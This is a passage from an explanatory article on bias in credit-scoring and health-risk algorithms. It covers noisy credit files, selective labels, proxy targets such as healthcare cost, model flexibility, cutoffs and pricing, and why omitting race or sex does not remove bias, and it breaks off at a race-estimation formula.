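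Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested whether these problems explain why predictions of default are less accurate for some Americans than for others. They built several models from the credit reports of 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. The most advanced models used 219 items from each report. They then trained separate models for minority and other applicants, and in another test gave the two groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much. The separate models relied on similar items in similar ways, which suggests that a missed payment, for example, means much the same thing in both groups.

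This is good evidence that under-representation isn't the main problem in large US credit datasets. It is weaker evidence for small lenders, because Blattner and Nelson's sample included more than 80,000 minority applicants, and few lenders have that many.

### Thin and noisy credit files

A credit file can be accurate and still contain too little to judge someone by. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025), about 7 million of the 258 million adults in the United States have no credit record, and another 25 million have a file too thin to score. Older estimates of the number with no record were higher. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, has cut its widely cited estimate for 2010 from 25.9 million adults to 13.5 million, according to American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*. It has also added almost as many people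 to its count of those with a record but no score.

Many people who do have a score have little information behind it. Imagine two applicants whose records both indicate a score of 720, in a population where the average is 650. The first has a long history, and her record is 90% reliable, meaning that 90% of the variation among records like hers reflects real differences in creditworthiness. The second has one credit card and a record that is 50% reliable. A sensible lender relies on each record only as far as it is reliable, and on the average for the rest:

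$$0.9 \times 720 + 0.1 \times 650 = 713$$
$$0.5 \times 720 + 0.5 \times 650 = 685$$

A lender with a cutoff of 700 approves the first applicant and rejects the second. The lender's estimate for the second applicant is correct on average, since people with records like hers average 685. But if her true creditworthiness is 720, she is denied a loan she should have received because her record doesn't show it.

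The weights come from a standard result in statistics, which Blattner and Nelson use in their model of lending. If a record indicates $s$, the population average is $\mu$, and both true creditworthiness and the errors in records follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

$$\frac{h s + h_0 \mu}{h + h_0}$$

where $h$ is 1 divided by the variance of the errors and $h_0$ is 1 divided by the variance of true creditworthiness. Reliability is $h/(h+h_0)$. It is 50% when the errors vary as much as the people do.

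Noise has the opposite effect on applicants below the average. If both records had indicated 580, the estimates would be 587 and 615, and a lender with a cutoff of 600 would accept only the applicant with the unreliable record. Whether noise lowers a whole group's approval rate therefore depends on how selective the lender is. The table compares two groups with the same distribution of true creditworthiness, which has an average of 650 and a standard deviation of 50.

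| Cutoff | Approved if records are 90% reliable | Approved if records are 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 85% | 92% |
| 700 | 15% | 8% |

At the higher cutoff, the group with noisy records gets about half as many loans, even though its members are just as creditworthy and every estimate is calibrated.

Blattner and Nelson measured how much noisier real credit scores are for some groups. They combined the TransUnion credit bureau records of 50 million people with property records and marketing data, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses. They checked how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, had predicted default among mortgage applicants. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. A score that predicts nothing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC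 of 1. The AUC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes.

About half of each gap came from the contents of the credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores also worked less well for people who had defaulted before or had held only a few types of loan. The other half, which is harder to explain, was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and adding data on payday loans didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers may have less stable incomes, which would make their first default harder for anyone to predict.

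To estimate the effect of this noise, they fitted a model of how mortgage lenders combine credit scores with other information. In that model, the standard deviation of errors in minority applicants' scores was about 2.2 times that of errors in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approval rates by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants, the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because better information also showed that some applicants were riskier than they had looked. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that errors are normally distributed and that lenders know how reliable each applicant's information is.

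Blattner and Nelson concluded that better algorithms can't fix the problem, because the information isn't in the files. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, disagree. They trained a machine learning model on credit reports from another bureau, Experian, for a panel of 1 million households, and compared it with a conventional credit score. Both predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. Their data didn't include race, so they compared areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic with all other areas.

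| Group | AUC of conventional score | AUC of machine learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else by income | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 or older | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Mostly Black or Hispanic areas | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model was more accurate than the conventional score for everyone, with the largest improvement for the groups for which the conventional score had been least accurate. Thin files were very common in those groups. By Albanesi and Vamossy's definition, 93% of the lowest-income fifth had one, compared with 39% of everyone else. The conventional score was much less accurate on thin files than on thick ones, while the new model was almost equally accurate on both.

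The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, who tend to have better credit than the general population, and their own models only roughly matched the commercial score. Albanesi and Vamossy also found less encouraging results among people with mortgage records, where their model ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers about one percentile lower, relative to other borrowers, than the conventional score did. In both studies, conventional scores were less accurate for minority and low-income people. Outside the mortgage market, better models now seem able to narrow these gaps, though they didn't eliminate them. Albanesi and Vamossy accept that more informative data could narrow them further.

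### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they reject, which researchers call the selective labels problem. One response is to train the model as though the approved applicants were the whole population, as Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova describe in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). Kozodoi warns in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) that a model trained this way performs worse when a lender uses it on all applicants.

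How much this biases the model depends on how the lender made its earlier decisions. If the lender used only information in the data and approved at least some applicants of every kind, its borrowers are representative of applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Problems arise when the lender approved nobody of a certain kind, so the model's predictions for them are guesses, or when loan officers relied on information that was never recorded.

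In a hypothetical example, groups E and F each have 200 loan applicants, all with identical files. In each group, 100 applicants are solid, with a 95% chance of repaying, and 100 are shaky, with a 75% chance. Loan officers can tell solid applicants from shaky ones in an interview, but nobody records what they learn. The officers are prejudiced against F, so they approve everyone in E but only the solid applicants in F.

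The true repayment rate is 85% in both groups. In the lender's records it is 85% for E and 95% for F, because the loan officers approved only the strongest applicants from F. A model that learns from these repayments and can tell the groups apart will rate F as safer, which reverses the officers' prejudice. But if the lender assumes that everyone it rejected would have defaulted, F's apparent repayment rate falls to 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, and the model will be heavily biased against F.

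Rambachan and Roth's *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) makes the same point more generally. A model inherits the bias of past decisions if it learns to predict the decisions themselves, or if its designers count everyone who wasn't selected as a failure. If it learns from accurately recorded outcomes of the people who were selected, it may instead favor the group that the past decisions discriminated against. The model is still biased in that case, but not in the direction that the slogan "bias in, bias out" implies.

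Lenders have tried for decades to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. One simple method, augmentation, gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), augmentation assumes that the chance of default doesn't depend on whether the lender accepted the loan. That assumption fails for group F, where counting each of the 100 solid borrowers twice would still give a repayment rate of 95%. The economist James Heckman developed a more elaborate method, which models the lender's decision and the borrower's default together.

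Other methods use a model to label rejected applicants. The procedure in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) first filters these applicants, then uses a fairly simple model to estimate the risk of those who remain. The lender adds only the cases with confident predictions to its training data, including more presumed defaulters than presumed good borrowers. It then trains a different type of model on the enlarged dataset. Using two types reduces the chance that a model will be trained on its own errors.

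These methods can improve predictions. Kozodoi's version of self-labeling, for example, beat earlier methods on a real credit dataset. But all of these methods replace missing facts with assumptions. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the usual assumption in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

It is better to find out what actually happened, and Blattner and Nelson did this in two ways. They followed rejected mortgage applicants' other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, and counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind within two years as a defaulter. They also used the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in lower-income areas. Banks approve more borrowers shortly before an examination, and the extra borrowers would otherwise have narrowly missed approval.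 Their default rate therefore shows the risk near the cutoff, where the previous section's test looks for discrimination. The rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives no sign that these banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

A lender can also approve some people it would normally refuse, to learn which of them repay. Some financial technology companies already do this, according to Blattner, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a repaid loan and $6,000 lost on a default, 100 test loans to people with a 20% risk of default would lose $40,000 on average. If their risk turned out to be only 10%, the same loans would earn $30,000 on average, and the lender would have found a group of customers it had been wrongly refusing.

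Without such tests, a lender that retrains its model on its own approvals can make an early mistake permanent. In the earlier example of a small group with 20 past borrowers and a true risk of 10%, three of them might happen to default. The lender would then estimate the risk at 15% and stop lending to the group. When it retrained the model a year later, it would have no new borrowers from the group, so the estimate would still be 15%. If the group had looked too safe by chance instead, the lender would have kept lending, and the new repayment records would have corrected the estimate. Errors against a group can therefore last much longer than errors in its favor.

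Blattner and Nelson describe a similar loop, which they call "credit score hysteresis", across the whole credit market. People who can't get credit don't build a record, so their scores stay noisy and lenders keep refusing them. The loop is a plausible inference from their results, but they didn't measure its strength.

### When the data reflect real differences

One objection to much of this is that some groups do repay less often, so a model that reflects the difference is accurate rather than biased. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people and found strong evidence that the differences are real. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black and 47% of white individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, so the scores understated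 the difference between the groups.

Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce this pattern when groups differ in their true risk. People who score above their group's average have usually had some luck in their records, and their true risk tends to be higher than the score implies. The reverse holds for people who score below their group's average. A score of 650 is above the average for Black people of this age (601) and below the average for white people (701), so it tends to understate risk for Black people and overstate it for white people.

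By age 25, over 69% of Black individuals already had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white individuals. Most of these late payments were on credit cards, student loans and ordinary bills, so Bakker and colleagues doubt that worse loan terms were the main cause. More than a decade of income data explained only 30% of the racial gap in repayment. They also found that children who spent longer in places where people repay their debts were more likely to repay as adults. Early missed payments may partly cause thin files, in which case the loop that Blattner and Nelson describe doesn't begin with the lender.

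The objection holds when the labels record repayment, the records are equally complete for every group, and the training data cover the kinds of people who apply. It fails in the case of the loan officers who approved 90 of 100 applicants in one group and 70 in the other, because the two groups were equally sound. It also fails for group F, whose recorded repayment rate depended on the officers' choices as well as the borrowers' behavior.

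An accurate group average also doesn't guarantee accurate judgments of individuals. Bakker and colleagues found that, among people who had no serious delinquency in the four years after they were scored, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's. The impossibility results make some gap of this kind unavoidable, but its size depends on how good the predictions are. When Albanesi and Vamossy replaced the conventional score with a better model that used the same kind of credit reports, low-income people who did not later default rose by about six percentiles in the ranking, equivalent to about 33 points on their credit score.

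## Bias from design choices

Two lenders with identical records can treat the same applicants very differently, because each has to decide what its model should predict, how complex a pattern it may fit, and how to turn a prediction into an approval and a price. Each may also have several equally accurate models to choose from. Any of these choices can unfairly disadvantage a group, even if the records are accurate.

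### What the model predicts

The clearest example comes from health care. US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using risk scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

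The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Judged by its own target, the software was almost unbiased. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and white patients with the same score cost $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If $R$ is the risk score, $C$ is cost and $H$ is the number of chronic conditions, then

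$$E(C \mid R, \text{Black}) \approx E(C \mid R, \text{white})$$
$$E(H \mid R, \text{Black}) > E(H \mid R, \text{white})$$

The score was calibrated for cost but not for illness because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as trouble getting to appointments, less trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people who receive less spending for the same level of illness. The bias came from using accurate billing records as a measure of need.

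To find out how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3% by risk.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
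| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but hardly changed the share of avoidable costs, which a care program has the best chance of reducing.

The study's best-known figure is larger but comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally sick, which raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a model makes its predictions, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

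Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled; they would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each level of the score. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and also found that, at equal scores, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, 48,772 more in total. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

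A flawed target also changes which features are worth including, because adding information can make the model worse at its intended task. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem using the same case. Distance from a clinic, for instance, might help predict spending, because people who live far away go less often. Adding it would then make the model better at predicting cost but worse at finding sick people who live far from a clinic.

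Lenders can also choose among several measurable stand-ins for a good customer. Suppose a lender can fund only three of these four imaginary applicants, and every figure is accurate.

| Applicant | Chance of default | Chance of paying late | Expected profit on this loan | Expected profit including later business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree | 2% | 5% | $174 | $274 |
| Nurse | 4% | 10% | $720 | $1,720 |
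| Roofer | 6% | 50% | $768 | $1,268 |
| Graduate | 9% | 15% | $370 | $3,370 |

The lender loses $6,000 on a default, as before. If they don't default, the nurse and the graduate each pay $1,000 in interest. The retiree repays early and pays $300 in interest, while the roofer, whose work is seasonal, pays $1,000 in interest and $200 in late fees.

The four targets produce four different rankings. A lender that predicts default will turn down the graduate, and one that predicts late payment will turn down the roofer. A lender that predicts profit will turn down the retiree, whether or not it counts later business, even though the retiree is the safest borrower of the four. A model that predicts a customer's lifetime value will tend to rank older people lower because they have fewer years of borrowing ahead of them, and age is a protected characteristic.

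*Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) criticizes an earlier study for assuming that lenders try to maximize the value of their loans, when in practice they care about the profitability of the whole business. A lender that earns most of its money from repeat customers may therefore behave differently from what such studies assume.

### How flexible the model is

The conventional credit model is a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. More flexible models can also fit curved relationships and combinations of features, such as a rule that heavy debt matters mainly for people with unsteady incomes. They usually predict better on average, but they raise some people's estimated risk.

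In the next example, two groups, J and K, have the same average debt, and risk depends only on debt. The simple model is a straight line, so it adds the same amount of risk for each step in debt. The table shows the line that fits best.

| Debt | True risk of default | Straight-line estimate | Borrowers in J | Borrowers in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | 80 | 20 |
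| High | 16% | 14% | 20 | 80 |

A flexible model would find the true risks. The average estimate would stay at 8%, but estimates would fall by four percentage points for people with medium debt and rise by two for everyone else. Estimated risk would therefore fall for most of J and rise for most of K. At the earlier cutoff of about 14.3%, the lender approved everyone when it used the straight line. With the flexible model, it would refuse everyone with high debt, which is 17% of J and 44% of K.

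Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) show in *Predictably Unequal?* that whenever a lender moves to a more flexible model, the new predictions have the same average as the old ones but are more spread out, so some borrowers gain and others lose. To find out which borrowers would gain or lose, the researchers used data on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and counted borrowers as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regressions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions. None of the main models used the borrower's race as an input.

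The random forest predicted somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.857 for the better logistic regression. In an earlier version of the study, summarized on VoxEU, the random forest lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues then estimated what would happen if competing lenders used each model to decide whom to approve and what interest rate to charge. The rates below are in percentage points relative to the market average.

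| Group | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Rate, logistic regression | Rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Approvals rose in every group, most of all for Black borrowers. But the gap between the average interest rates of Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, an increase worth about $90 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Part of this increase comes from newly approved borrowers, who pay high rates. Among people whom lenders would approve under both models, the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers and white and Asian borrowers still grew, from about 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points. Whether the new technology helped Black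 borrowers therefore depends on how much the extra approvals are worth compared with slightly higher rates for the rest of them.

A flexible model could also hurt a group by using other data to predict who belongs to it, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose debt had no effect on risk, but members of K defaulted more often for reasons missing from the data, such as less family wealth. A straight line fitted to risk and debt would be flat, because K's members are equally common at low and high debt. A flexible model would assign more risk to low and high debt, because most of K is there. It would then overestimate the risk of J's members with low or high debt.

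To separate the two effects, they added race to the logistic regression, then replaced it with a random forest that also included race. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from inferring race, the first step should have produced most of the improvement. It produced about 8% of it by two measures of accuracy and 31% by a third. When they added race last instead, it accounted for 6% to 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the random forest's flexibility. This is good evidence about the source of the extra accuracy but less direct evidence about the source of the higher prices, which the calculation did not break down.

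A more recent paper, *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026), found larger differences. It compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. The models did not use sensitive characteristics. The adverse impact ratio for a disadvantaged group, defined by ethnicity and social position, was 0.67 with logistic regression and 0.58 with a neural network. The neural network was more accurate (an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734). Even with logistic regression, good borrowers in this group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to get a loan than good borrowers outside it.

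As with any approval ratio, the lower figure doesn't prove that the neural network was less fair. The logistic regression's mean squared error was 0.162, but if the test cases defaulted at the same 15.2% rate, giving everyone a risk of 15.2% would have produced a lower error of about 0.129. The model could rank applicants, but its probabilities were probably poorly calibrated, which would matter if a lender used them to set prices.

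In Albanesi and Vamossy's study, a more flexible model improved the accuracy of scores most for disadvantaged groups, so flexibility doesn't always work against them. Fuster's result depends on how each group's features are distributed in the US mortgage market, so a lender has to measure the effect on its own applicants.

### Cutoffs and prices

Once a model has scored the applicants, the lender must pick a cutoff. Making the cutoff stricter can be harder on the group with more risky applicants at some points and easier on it at others. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (2024) found that neither fairness nor profit rose or fell steadily as the cutoff changed.

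Here is how this can happen with 100 applicants from each of two groups, L and M.

| Risk of default | Applicants in L | Applicants in M | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 30 | $860 |
| 8% | 50 | 20 | $440 |
| 13% | 10 | 40 | $90 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 | −$400 |

The lender makes the most money, $86,900, by approving everyone with a risk of up to 13%. It then approves 90 people in each group, for an adverse impact ratio of 1.0. With a 10% cutoff, it makes $82,400, only about 5% less, but it turns away 40 more people in M and 10 more in L, and the ratio falls to 0.625. With a 5% cutoff, the ratio is 1.0 again.

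Moving the cutoff slightly from the point that maximizes profit changes profit little, because the lender roughly breaks even on the applicants affected. A manager may therefore choose 10% over 13% just because it is a round number, but the choice decides whether the 40 people in M get a loan. If the lender has a good reason to be cautious, such as fear of a recession, the stricter cutoff may be justified. Otherwise the disparity is hard to defend, even though the lender treats everyone with the same risk alike.

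Prices leave more room for unfairness, because lenders may base them on things other than risk. Some customers compare many offers and others take the first one. A lender that can tell them apart can charge the second kind more, which economists call pricing by willingness to pay. If the lender asks for interest of $r$ dollars from a customer with a risk of default $p$, its expected profit is

$$a(r)\,\left[(1-p)\,r - p \times 6{,}000\right]$$

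where $a(r)$ is the chance that the customer accepts. Suppose this chance falls in a straight line from 100% at no interest to zero at some maximum price. The most profitable price is then halfway between the lender's break-even price and that maximum. At a 6% risk, the lender breaks even at about $383. It will charge $691 to a customer whose maximum is $1,000, and $1,191 to an equally safe customer whose maximum is $2,000.

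The second customer pays $500 more for reasons unrelated to risk. She might live far from other lenders, have no time to compare offers, or expect other lenders to reject her because they have before. If such circumstances are more common in one group, its members will pay more than equally safe borrowers in other groups, even if the risk model is perfect. Under the definition in the first section, whether this is bias depends on whether the grounds for the higher price are appropriate. Charging someone more for credit because others have refused her seems hard to justify, although a defender of the practice can point out that airlines also charge passengers different fares for the same flight.

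Checking approval rates or calibration would not reveal the markup, but comparing profits across groups, as Coots and colleagues did, could.

High interest rates can also cause some of the defaults they are supposed to cover, since larger payments are harder to make. Fuster and colleagues accounted for this when they estimated interest rates. In their data, the link between rates and default was about 1.7 times as strong as the effect of rates on default, so they adjusted it downward. Because of that effect, a borrower who is charged too much still becomes somewhat more likely to default, and if she does, her default would seem to confirm the lender's judgment that she was risky.

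### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can usually choose among several models with similar accuracy, a situation called model multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two forms of it. In procedural multiplicity, models are equally accurate but work differently internally, for instance by giving features different weights. In predictive multiplicity, models are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for particular people.

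Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from a minority group, and two models that each misjudge 100 people.

| | Misjudged in the majority (800) | Misjudged in the minority (200) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 64 (8%) | 36 (18%) | 90% |
| Second model | 80 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 90% |

This could happen if the first model relied on years at the same address and the second on years in the same job, and if people in the minority moved house more often. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model. The models would disagree about at least 32 and at most 200 applicants, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

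A model can treat two applicants differently even when it makes the same decision about both. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine a model that approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model counts debt more heavily against the first applicant and income more heavily in favor of the second. If both took on more debt, the first could lose access to credit sooner.

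There is disagreement about how often a fairer model of equal accuracy exists. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Emily Black and colleagues, who believe that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy". They conclude that developers should test for disparate impact and look for a less discriminatory alternative. The article also quotes the opposing view, that the most accurate model will probably be more accurate than the best equitable one.

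One argument on Black's side is that average accuracy is a weak constraint on how a model treats a small group. If a model knows everyone's true risk, and a second model overstates the risk by 10 points for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, the second model's mean squared error is higher by only

$$0.05 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0005$$

Few developers would notice if a model overstated risk for a small group, because this would add little to the model's total error. The same overstatement for a group ten times as large would add ten times as much error, so equally accurate models can differ less in their predictions for large groups. The choice of model cannot remove every disparity, because of the impossibility results.

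Alcarva's results suggest that the two sides may be comparing against different baselines. One model used adversarial debiasing, which penalizes a model during training when its output reveals an applicant's group. Alcarva reports that it had an adverse impact ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765. Both figures are better than those for ordinary logistic regression, so a lender switching from logistic regression could become both fairer and more accurate. However, the model's AUC is 2.7 points lower than the neural network's. Some lenders look for models that perform equally well with smaller disparities, a practice that *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) explores through interviews.

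### Whether bias lies only in the data

People who say that bias lies only in the data have a reasonable argument. If two groups had the same mix of features and outcomes, and a model didn't use group membership, no choice of target, model or cutoff could produce a systematic difference between them. Every example in this section depends on some difference between groups, such as how much the health system spends on them or how their debts are distributed. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", because it replaced the labels but not the statistical method.

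The hospital's records already included both costs and diagnoses, so choosing a different column to predict was enough to raise the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%, without correcting an error or recruiting more patients. A developer who blamed the data might have collected more billing records, which would have made the software better at predicting the wrong thing. The lender that moved its cutoff from 13% to 10% also created a large disparity without changing its data or model.

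This kind of bias therefore requires differences in the data, but the design determines how much harm those differences do and to whom. It usually makes little sense to split the harm between data and design by percentage, because when two causes work together, the split depends on which one is counted first. In Fuster and colleagues' calculation, race accounted for 31% of the improvement in one measure when they added it first and 6% when they added it last.

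The data limit what a better design can achieve. If the hospital had recorded only what it spent, its developers could not have trained a model on chronic conditions and might never have discovered that Black patients with the same score were sicker. A lender is similarly limited if it doesn't record which customers it overcharged or why people turned down its offers.

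## Why leaving out race and sex does not remove bias

The hospital software and the main mortgage models in the previous section did not use race, yet they affected racial groups differently. Many developers still believe that leaving out traits such as race and sex makes a model fair. People who run financial technology companies said so repeatedly in interviews for *Mindsets and Management* (2025). One, based in East Africa, said that ignoring gender gives every applicant "a very level playing field with anyone else".

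Researchers call a model blind if it doesn't receive protected characteristics and aware if it does. A blind model gives two applicants with identical features the same score, whatever their race or sex. It can still be biased, because other features may act as proxies for the missing characteristics. It can also be biased if people with identical features repay at different rates depending on their group, because it then predicts the average rate, which is wrong for both groups.

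### How other features replace the missing trait

One weak proxy reveals little, but a model can combine many of them. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and its application form records five facts that are each twice as common among women as among men. If just one of these is known about an applicant, the chance that she is a woman is two in three. If all five apply, and they are otherwise unrelated, the odds are

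$$2^5 = 32 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 97%. A lender that checked the five features one at a time might find nothing worth removing.

*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) tested whether a model could predict gender from the features that remained after gender was removed, and found that it could. The features with the most influence on credit scores, such as credit limit and repayment history, also carried information about gender.

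This shows that a credit model could work out an applicant's gender, but not that it does. A model trained to predict default benefits from a proxy for gender only if gender helps to predict default. Suppose it does: women default at 8% and men at 12%, for reasons that the lender hasn't recorded. The lender then adds a feature that has no effect on repayment, namely whether the applicant uses a certain shopping app. Half of the applicants use it, and 80% of the users are women, compared with 20% of the others. The blind model's estimates will be

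$$0.8 \times 8\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 8.8\% \quad \text{(users)}$$
$$0.2 \times 8\% + 0.8 \times 12\% = 11.2\% \quad \text{(others)}$$

People without the app now pay more because most of them are men. That includes the women among them, whose true risk is 8%.

How much bias remains after race and sex are left out depends on the labels, the outcomes a model is trained to predict. In Tenev's experiment, the added prejudice gave ethnicity a strong effect on the labels, so a model that was not given ethnicity still copied most of the prejudice. Fuster and colleagues predicted actual defaults and found that most of their flexible model's extra accuracy did not come from inferring race.

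Lenders can remove the proxies too, but most useful features are proxies to some degree. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) built a model by dropping race and every feature highly correlated with being Black, which it describes as the industry's common approach. One way to sort proxies is to ask whether a feature would still help predict default if the lender already knew the applicant's sex. The shopping app would not, so the lender loses no legitimate information by dropping it. Income would still help, even though it also differs between men and women, and a lender that dropped it could no longer recognize a woman who earns a lot.

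### When the same features mean different risks

Suppose the lender drops the app, and sex cannot be inferred from the remaining features. The lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, so the model now gives everyone a 10% risk of default. This is correct on average, since 10% of applicants do default.

If the lender loses $6,000 per default, as before, it breaks even by charging everyone about $667 in interest. To break even on each group separately, it would charge each woman $522 and each man $818, so each woman pays about $145 too much and each man about $151 too little. The lender makes an average of $133 on every loan to a woman and loses the same amount on every loan to a man.

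Averaging can also lead lenders to refuse people loans, as in the earlier example of the small group whose heavy debts were less risky than other people's.

In general, if $w$ is the share of women among people with features $x$, and $p_W$ and $p_M$ are the true risks of women and men with those features, a well-fitted blind model predicts

$$p(x) = w\,p_W(x) + (1-w)\,p_M(x)$$

If the features reveal everyone's sex, $w$ is always 0 or 1, and the blind model makes the same predictions as an aware one. If they reveal nothing about sex, $w$ is 50% for everyone in this example. Removing proxies therefore makes the model average the estimates for men and women together more. Without the shopping app, the average estimate for women rises from about 9.3% to 10%, so a lender that removed the app to protect women would charge most of them more.

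Some models use the trait in training but not in scoring. Tenev tested one that learns from ethnicity along with the other features. To score an applicant, it averages the predictions that person would receive as a member of each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Two people who differ only in ethnicity therefore get the same score. On the mortgage data with added prejudice, this lowered the denial rate for Hispanic or Latino applicants from the blind model's 17.3% to 13.5%, still above their real denial rate of 9.5%. When the prejudice was aimed at neighborhoods, Tenev also averaged over counties, which worked but gave up any legitimate information the county contained. The 2024 study of alternative data instead trained a model with race and then scored every applicant as if they were white.

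These methods keep a model from using proxies, but they don't stop the averaging. In the shopping app example, a model trained with sex as an input would learn that the app is irrelevant. Averaging its predictions for men and women would give everyone a predicted risk of 10%, and women would still overpay. Scoring everyone as a man would give them all 12%, so the lender would have to lower the predictions to match the overall risk.

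### Estimating race from a name and an address

To find out whether a real lender has this problem, an auditor needs to know borrowers' race and sex. US law requires mortgage lenders to ask for this information but generally forbids other lenders from asking. Auditors therefore usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the formula. For race $R$, surname $s$ and neighborhood $g$,

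$$P(R \mid s, g) \propto P(s \mid R)\,P(R \mid g)$$

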